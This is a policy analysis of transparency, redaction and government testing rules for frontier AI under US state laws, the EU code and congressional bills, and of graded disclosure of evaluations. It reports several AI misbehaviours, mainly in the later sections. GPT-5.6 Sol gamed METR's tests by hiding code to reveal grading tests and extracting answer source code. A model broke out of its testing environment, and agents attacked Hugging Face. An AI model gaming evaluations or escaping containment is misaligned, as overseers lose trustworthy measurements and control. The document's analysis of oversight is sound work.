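The developer's duty to publish begins when it releases the model. Its transparency report, which can be part of a system card, must summarise the risk assessment, the results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps the developer took under its framework. The developer could probably comply by writing that the model gave novices meaningful help with a toxin, that an outside firm took part in the tests, and that new filters now block such requests.

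If the developer publishes a fuller account, it may redact the name of the toxin and the prompts to protect public safety, and the design of the filters to protect its trade secrets. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, unless the explanation would reveal the secret. But SB 53 requires only "summaries", so a developer that leaves the group sizes and scores out of its summary has not redacted them and does not have to explain the omission.

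State officials see little more than the public does, because SB 53 does not require the developer to send them the unredacted report, only to keep the redacted material for five years. The attorney general could presumably demand the missing passages in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was wrong. An employee might provide that reason, since a developer may not punish staff who manage these risks for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

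An outside researcher would have the conclusion but no way to check it. If the model made no difference, a gap as large as 12 of 20 people against 4 of 20 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. With 3 of 5 against 1 of 5, the percentages would be the same, but a gap that large would occur by chance about half the time. The developer could publish the same summary in both cases.

Developers often publish more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which predates the law, gave the group sizes and average scores in its biology trial. A company could stop publishing such figures and still comply with the law.

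The example also assumes that the developer releases the model. A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to sell and uses it only inside the company never has to publish a transparency report. Giving an outside tester access does not create that duty either, because access mainly for evaluation is not deployment under the law.

### What the EU regulator sees

Under the EU code, the same developer would have to give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a full Model Report by the time it put the model on the European market. It could redact only what national security law required. The office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if it has an interim version and thinks the developer is acting in good faith. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to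 replace them. Each update must list what changed and why.

The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the developer's evaluations and results. An official could learn that the toxin test involved 40 people and then ask how the experts scored the plans. SB 53 gives California officials no similar right.

The public version can contain very little detail. The code calls for "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers don't have to mark or explain what they remove, and they don't have to publish a summary at all for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The code's transparency chapter recommends that developers publish their technical documentation but does not require it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

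Article 78 of the AI Act applies to the information the AI Office receives, as the code confirms in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It requires officials, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, national security, classified information and the conduct of investigations. An outsider can still request the reports under the EU's general law on access to documents. But the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It can also refuse on public-security grounds without weighing the public interest.

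Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against new models, and developers of older ones have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

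CAISI and UK AISI have no such power, so they have more need than the Commission to be tactful about their findings. However, Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation or even to announce that one took place. The EU could therefore get better access than UK AISI but publish less.

It also needs qualified staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and copy the British institute's recruitment methods. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest obligations, and the Commission likewise describes the chapter as relevant to a small number of providers. A staff of 100 could examine that many companies' reports closely, but a much smaller team might have to accept most of them without checking.

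### Do redaction rights defeat the purpose?

Critics of the state laws can argue that the right to redact cancels the duty to publish, because the permitted grounds cover nearly everything a developer might want to hide. A testing method can be a trade secret, publishing a bad result can help attackers, and almost any detail about weapons or hacking relates to national security. The developer also decides which redactions are necessary and writes the justification for them, which it can shorten if a full explanation would reveal too much.

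Readers of a redacted transparency report also cannot sue under these laws, because only the attorney general can seek the fines. A public-records request would not help either, since the state does not normally hold the full text. By contrast, a person who files a federal FOIA request can ask a judge to review each exemption, as Protect Democracy has done. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine for that second company would be $600 million.

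Supporters can reply that a redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, so a developer cannot remove text just because it is embarrassing. Readers also learn much more from a visible gap with a stated reason than from silence. By contrast, nobody has to report that a review under Executive Order 14409 took place, let alone mark what is missing from an account of it. The developer also has to keep the redacted text for five years, so a false justification could be discovered later. All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

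The reply is fairly convincing about actual redactions. The toxin example suggests that the word "summaries" is a bigger weakness, because a developer can leave out an unfavorable number without marking a gap, giving a reason or keeping a copy. The ban on misleading statements would cover a summary that reversed the result, but probably not one that was just vague. A short list of required figures, such as the number of participants and each group's scores, would help readers more than tighter limits on redaction.

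Illinois best addresses the complaint that nobody checks developers' redactions. From 2028, auditors must have access to unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the Act. They judge compliance with the whole section that contains the publication rules, including the rule that a redaction must be necessary. An auditor who finds that a developer cited national security to hide a poor score should therefore report it.

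The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, and the state gets the same redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, but did not require developers to hand them over.

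An auditor's main task is to check whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the toxin test or judge whether 20 people per group were enough. A developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass. The audit is useful for public accountability but falls well short of peer review. A New York State Senate bill would add third-party verifiers to the RAISE Act, and their job would also be to check compliance with the developer's own framework.

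Official evidence of how these laws work will arrive slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised, combined information about incidents in January 2027, and New York must follow in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. None of the three states has to count redactions in these reports or assess whether they were justified. For models released in 2026, the best evidence is system cards, which developers can use as transparency reports under SB 53. Readers can check whether a card covers the required subjects, but they cannot tell from the card alone whether it summarises a test fairly.

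### Whether the laws reach government tests

None of the state laws requires government testers such as CAISI, the NSA and NNSA to publish anything, or imposes any other duty on them. The laws apply to developers, and New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, which excludes public bodies.

The laws can still lead a developer to publish a government's findings, though not reliably. A large developer must summarise the results of assessments "conducted pursuant to" its own framework. If the framework relies on CAISI's tests, the summary should arguably include the results of those tests. If CAISI tests the model under a separate agreement, the developer may only need to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer writes its own framework, so it has some control over which case applies.

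All three states let developers redact results they would otherwise have to report, either for national security or to comply with federal law, which covers anything classified. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If CAISI's agreements forbid companies to disclose its findings, and if they count as contracts, SB 53 would not require companies to publish those findings even when nothing is classified. The agreements are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a conflict exists. New York's law has no exception for federal contracts.

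None of these laws could easily force disclosure of NNSA's tests of Claude. Anthropic has never seen the details of the tests, so it cannot summarise them. It might have to publish the high-level metrics it receives if they form part of its own risk assessment and contain no Restricted Data.

The exception for federal contracts may also matter for models the government buys. SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party for use, and the definition does not exclude government customers. A new version of Claude Gov might therefore need a report, unless the contract forbids one. The report might not contain much, since the laws exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to assess what the Defense Department might lawfully do with the model.

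Of all these provisions, the ban on misleading statements may affect government testing the most. California could fine a developer that told customers a federal review had found no serious danger when it knew otherwise, even if the findings stayed secret. But the attorney general would have to learn of the findings to bring a case, and might need federal permission to use them in court.

The EU code goes further by limiting redactions in the regulator's copy to those that national security law requires. An ordinary confidentiality agreement with CAISI is not such a law, so a signatory whose Model Report relied on CAISI's unclassified findings might have to show them to the AI Office, even though it could not show them to the American public. The code also asks each developer to describe in its framework whether, and by what process, input from governments affects its decisions to release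 a model. The regulator could then learn something about what follows a government test, which is usually the hardest of the six questions to answer. But the public may see only a summary of the framework.

New York could do the most to improve this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the office that administers it consider more publication requirements to help safety and transparency. The office could require every transparency report to list each outside test of the model, including government tests, with the tester's name, the dates, the version tested and whether the safeguards were on. A developer that could not give a test's result would have to name the law or agreement that prevented disclosure. The office could also require an unredacted copy of each report, so that officials could compare it with the public one. Developers would probably object that a state office could protect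 the secrets in that copy less well than a federal agency. Unless Congress overrides the state's rules, New York could meet much of that objection by letting its officials read the copy on the developer's premises, as Illinois does for auditors.

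## Bills in Congress on federal testing

Several proposals in Congress would go further than the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Some would make federal testing compulsory, one would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, and others would license private organisations to check developers. The proposals with the strongest testing powers do little to inform the public. The strongest publication rules apply to developers, and there is little sign in any of the proposals that government testers would have to publish their own results.

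| Proposal | Who tests | Compulsory? | After a bad result | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Yes | A report to the developer, with no power to block release | Nothing guaranteed |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NSA | Yes | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | No publication duty reported |
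| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | CAISI | No | Limits on regulators' use of what the developer shared | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Developers, with licensed private assessors | Yes | Recommended changes, and emergency orders for imminent risks | Redacted reports from developers and assessors |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside experts | Yes | Undecided | Developers' disclosures of risks |

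### Compulsory tests with secret results

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. A year later, after attacks by AI agents that summer, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

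One bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which already houses the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The programme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

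The bill only requires developers to cooperate, though. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could still release a model that had failed every test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new funding and argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would still amount to regulation in practice. That fairly describes the burden on developers, but disclosure and fines would not keep a dangerous model off the market.

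The bill calls for classified testing and, where feasible, for the department to arrange independent outside assessments, which would also be classified. Experts could therefore check the department's work without the public learning what they concluded. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight that included a summary of the test outcomes. The plan would be updated at least once a year. The bill does not require anyone to publish the plan or specify which parts belong in a classified annex. A committee could release an unclassified version, but a summary of trends might not name any models.

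On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, went further by proposing the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would test for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range than the executive order covers. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the government missed its deadline.

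The deadline would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but it would make releases hard to interpret. A model might reach customers because the NSA found no problems, because the developer fixed the problems the NSA found, or because the NSA ran out of time. A short public notice could tell customers which of these had happened. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no public notice, report to Congress, classified annex or role for outside experts.

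Compulsory access would weaken one of the main reasons for secrecy, because developers could not respond to a harsh report by withholding their next model from the NSA. Congress could therefore demand more disclosure than it could from a voluntary programme, but the sponsors do not seem to have done so.

### A legal basis for CAISI

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June, shortly after officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The bill would make the centre permanent and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

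The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress gave the centre for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

Testing would remain voluntary under the *AI Security and Innovation Act*. A summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk describes the evaluations as confidential and lists protections against public disclosure and regulatory use of the information companies share.

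Whether CAISI could still publish test results under the bill depends on what counts as shared information. If the term covers only model weights and trade secrets, CAISI could still publish scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. If it also covers test results, the bill could make the halt in publication, which officials can now reverse at any time, a legal obligation. The limit on regulatory use might also keep a serious finding from an agency that could act on it. The bill could therefore give the centre more money and staff while leaving the public with less information than it had in 2024.

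### From the Obernolte–Trahan draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. It would also put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office explains that the centre would license private "independent verification organizations" to judge whether large developers were adequately controlling catastrophic risks. Developers would publish their own risk assessments, with redactions. The verification organizations would report to CAISI, and the summary does not mention a public version of their reports.

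On 23 July the two representatives introduced a revised version of the draft's rules on model safety as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It leaves out CAISI and gives the licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also adds much more disclosure. The strictest rules cover developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, puts that at roughly five companies. For these companies, the bill works as follows:

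1. At least every six months, a licensed assessor reports on its methods, any limits on its access, the weaknesses it found and the changes it recommends.
2. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify what it removed or put in a confidential annex.
3. If a federal or participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full report to do so.
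4. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings.

The power to have findings reproduced is closer to peer review than anything in the state laws. Developers would also have to give federal officials an unredacted copy of any transparency report they redact, which California's law does not require. Five companies reporting twice a year would produce about ten assessment reports, few enough for a small office to check carefully. But *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists many other duties for the Under Secretary, including writing rules, granting licences and reviewing incident reports.

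Outsiders would have less power than officials. A researcher could not ask for a review of a redaction, and the bill exempts from FOIA the assessment reports and supporting material that the Under Secretary receives. Assessors would mainly judge a developer's safety framework and controls, and the bill does not specifically require them to retest the model.

Incident reports would be even more secret. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced model had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, however, a developer would report a loss of control to the Under Secretary in confidence within 72 hours. Congress and the president would receive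 only anonymised, combined information once a year, beginning by January 2028.

The bill also lets a developer delay publishing its transparency report if it supplies the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons and sends the report to the Under Secretary. The delay lasts until the developer releases the model without those obligations. An early release to trusted partners might therefore produce no public report, and a model sold only to the Defense Department might never have one.

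The commerce secretary could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order.

The secretary would have to put the factual basis for a finding in writing. But the bill requires a technical assessment only if the secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding". This gives the department a reason to keep its methods secret, because publishing them would oblige it to apply them before acting. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring the assessment in all cases except emergencies.

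### Security agency or civilian testers

Gottheimer argued at an event on 17 November that outside organisations can help developers test models but lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government review. He is right about clearances when a test uses classified information, as NNSA's tests of Claude did. But the government grants clearances, so it could clear more outside experts. Most of UK AISI's published findings on hacking came from tests that an uncleared expert could at least assess.

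His point about capacity is harder to judge. The NSA has far more people and money than CAISI, but its main expertise is in codes and computer networks, and his bill would also have it assess whether models help with chemical and biological weapons. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues instead that private specialists have more capacity than the government, along with expertise and competitive incentives. It says the Commerce Department should therefore set licensing standards and step in only when a risk is imminent. But competition might also reward assessors who are easy on their clients. The FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence to discourage this, but it also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

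Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, has proposed using both government and outside testers. Her framework of 7 October, which has no legislative text, would have NIST set safety standards. Independent auditors would confirm that developers met them before release, and developers would have to give qualified testers the access they needed, according to MeriTalk. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that weapons-related tests might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether AI agents deceive their operators. The aide said penalties would be negotiated later.

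This division makes sense and would let much of the testing take place without classified material. The framework also calls for developers to disclose risks and what they are doing about them. Neither MeriTalk nor Roll Call mentions a classified annex, regular reports to Congress, or a requirement that the government publish its own methods or results. Choosing civilian testers does not guarantee public reports, as CAISI's silence since June shows. Congress could give the NSA the weapons tests and still require it to publish a short notice of each one.

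### What pre-emption would remove

For three years, the June draft would have pre-empted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by existing state laws into a maximum.

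The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower, covering state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Replacing those laws with the federal bill would have some benefits for test results, because the bill has a better system for checking redactions and would subject the largest developers to regular outside assessments wherever they are based.

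The bill could also replace the states' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk with one that covers only what a developer knowingly puts in its transparency report. A developer that told customers in a speech that a secret federal review had found no danger would not break that rule. Ordinary fraud and consumer-protection laws would still apply. The bill could also stop New York from using its rule-making power to demand a list of government tests.

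According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. That would answer most of Carson's objection and let states experiment with better disclosure rules, but developers would not get the single national standard that the original sponsors promised them. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

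### What the new majorities can change

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Obernolte's CAISI bill has advanced furthest, with a committee vote in June. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate commerce committee, the FRONTIER Act to two House committees, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill to the House energy and commerce committee and the House intelligence committee. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will need to be reintroduced.

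Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell could chair the commerce committee again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names Mark Warner of Virginia as a possible chair of the intelligence committee, which oversees the spy agencies. He has proposed a testing process led by NIST, so he might prefer civilian testing even in that role.

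Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. President Trump has dismissed the danger of an AI takeover as a hoax and could veto a testing bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes and all Democrats vote to override, that means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The CAISI bill might avoid a veto, since Republicans on the committee supported it and testing would stay voluntary. Amending it to protect the centre's right to publish would therefore be valuable, although some of those Republicans might then withdraw their support.

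Congress could also add a publication rule to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Members of both parties are already trying to attach chip export limits to this year's version.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. In August, Democrats wrote to the administration about CAISI's silence, but as the minority they could not compel an answer. From January, the committees they control can subpoena officials and documents, including the framework for EO 14409 and CAISI's unpublished assessments. The White House could claim executive privilege and delay disclosure in court. Committees could read classified passages in closed session and publish a report on the rest.

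They may also disagree over who should investigate. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' powers. Currently, the intelligence committees oversee the NSA, and the science and commerce committees oversee CAISI. A select committee with cleared staff could more easily compare the two agencies' test results for the same model.

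## Proposals for graded public reporting of tests

Congress could require federal testers to report on their work without requiring them to publish all of it. Researchers have worked out several levels of disclosure between silence and full publication, though mostly with private testers in mind. The US government also handles secret software flaws under public rules, but officials have not always delivered the reports they promised under that process.

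### Four levels of disclosure

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

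*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes four levels at which evaluators could report their tests to the public.

| Level | What the public gets | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even the fact of the review | It exposes no weaknesses or trade secrets, so developers may be readier to take part | Outsiders can't judge the review or press the developer to fix anything |
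| A statement | The developer's name, and the purpose and dates of the review | No review takes place entirely out of sight, and the developer risks little | Readers may mistake the review for evidence of safety |
| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge how far to trust the findings, and evaluators have less to write and check | Readers can't examine the evidence, and the two sides may argue over what to leave out |
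| A detailed report | All of this, plus methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | Readers can tell firm conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn from the work | It takes longer to prepare, risks exposing more secrets and may put developers off |

Experience so far gives little support to the paper's recurring worry about putting developers off. METR has published weaknesses that it found at Anthropic, and Anthropic has since promised evaluators permanent access. The evidence from OpenAI is weaker, because the company could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Developers might be less comfortable with evaluators who could publish without restriction.

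With either kind of report, the developer would have a limited time to correct errors and ask for redactions of sensitive information. The evaluators would keep control of the text and could say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. This would help readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a blacked-out passage was a server address or the main piece of evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on the Anthropic assessment, did not mark each omission, although METR could publish it without the companies' approval.

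The agreement could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues think this clause could persuade more developers to take part, but acknowledge that it would let developers keep bad findings from the public.

Using the clause could hurt the developer's reputation, because readers who see that a review ended and no report followed may suspect that the findings were bad. But readers would need to be able to tell a blocked report from a late one, so the public notice should also state that the developer used the clause. The paper does not require this. Charnock and colleagues ultimately recommend a stricter rule, under which evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and developers could not block their findings.

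### What STREAM asks for

Even a detailed report can omit information that readers need. To help prevent this, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in 2025, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests with 28 criteria. The criteria cover the threat behind a test, its construction and scoring, how testers drew out the model's ability, the model's performance, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum.

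Under the standard, testers should decide in advance what a score would mean, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing an awkward result. In one of its sample passages, a test of laboratory troubleshooting has a threshold of 60%, the average score of science undergraduates. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, since the multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further tests.

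STREAM also shows how to publish part of a dangerous question. Its sample item asks for a way to enhance a pathogen by genetic modification. STREAM blacks out the pathogen, the trait and the gene, but readers can still see that the answer must be a full laboratory protocol, that four steps of about 600 words have been removed from the sample answer, and that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test. A developer that withholds more than this loses no marks if an independent body vouches for the missing material.

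The standard grades only how well a test is reported, so a report could earn full marks while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model. Its first version covers only benchmarks and would need changes to apply to NNSA's red-teaming of Claude. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

### How three company reports measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reports on 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

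Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met or partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to 16. In the Opus 4 report, the account of any one test met or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and in the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met or partly met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, or a description of a result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

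All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they were marking the companies' reports against their own standard, but they let the companies' safety teams comment on the marks first. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it.

OpenAI's report shows how much an omitted detail can matter. It gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score of 59% on a virology test, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure.

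### Three scores for one model

An even larger difference appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs.

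GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
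|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

A simplified example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that would take a person 20 hours. It succeeds three times without cheating, succeeds four times by cheating and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably longer. If the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is about 20 hours. Discarding attempts also left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which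 is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Which rule to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting cheating as failure shows how well the model does the assigned work, but may understate its ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding flaws in the test software, a different skill that would matter to someone worried about hacking. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

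METR tested the model remotely and not as an embedded evaluator, but the four levels of disclosure apply just as well:

- With no information, a customer would not know that METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol.
- A statement would give the purpose and dates of the test. A customer might wrongly take it as approval.
- A careless summary could report 11.3 hours and stop there. By that figure the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A careful summary would add that cheating had made the measurement unreliable.
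- A detailed report would give all three estimates, the rule behind each and examples of the cheating. It would also explain why METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which was partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

The post METR published is close to a detailed report, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR writes that their review did not change its conclusions, and that it understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries a similar notice.

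The same problem could affect the classified benchmark under EO 14409. If the NSA's threshold were a 50% success rate, the model in the simplified example would fall below, at or above it depending on the scoring rule. UK AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so the NSA has probably had to choose a scoring rule too. It could publish that rule in a sentence without revealing any tasks.

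### Public rules for secret software flaws

The NSA already takes part in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which has public rules but secret decisions. When a US agency discovers a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, agencies use this process to decide whether to report it for repair or keep it for hacking. The agency that found the flaw recommends what to do, the others have five days to object, and a board votes if they can't agree. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it must review the decision each year.

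Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts the charter's history. The government wrote the charter in 2010 but kept the process secret until 2014, when officials revealed it to rebut a report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw. A lawsuit made the charter public in 2016. The first Trump administration published a revised charter in 2017, and the White House argued that accountability would build confidence among the people the process served. Officials did almost the opposite in 2026, when they withheld the framework for reviewing AI models.

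Publishing the charter let outsiders find gaps in it, such as the exemption for flaws the government buys under nondisclosure agreements and the lack of a board member representing the public. The board still kept its decisions on individual flaws secret. Publishing rules also does not show whether agencies follow them. According to Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, most agencies ignored the charter between 2010 and 2013, and only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, using its own procedure.

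Congress later required a yearly report to the intelligence committees. The statute, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, calls for an unclassified appendix stating how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows have been fixed. The appendices should be public and go back to 2018. By early 2025 only the one for fiscal year 2023 had appeared, published by Senator Ron Wyden.

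That document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, fits on one page. It reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of them from cases first submitted in earlier years. It lists the number repaired as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

The count of 39 disclosed flaws is nearly useless without the number the government kept. Officials had long claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true in 2023, they withheld about four at most, but the appendix does not rule out hundreds. Wyden's office told Zero Day that even the classified reports did not give the committees enough information for proper oversight.

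### The September pledges and the White House accord

Some AI companies have promised outsiders much more access than before, but they have said less about what the outsiders may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and their training (Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

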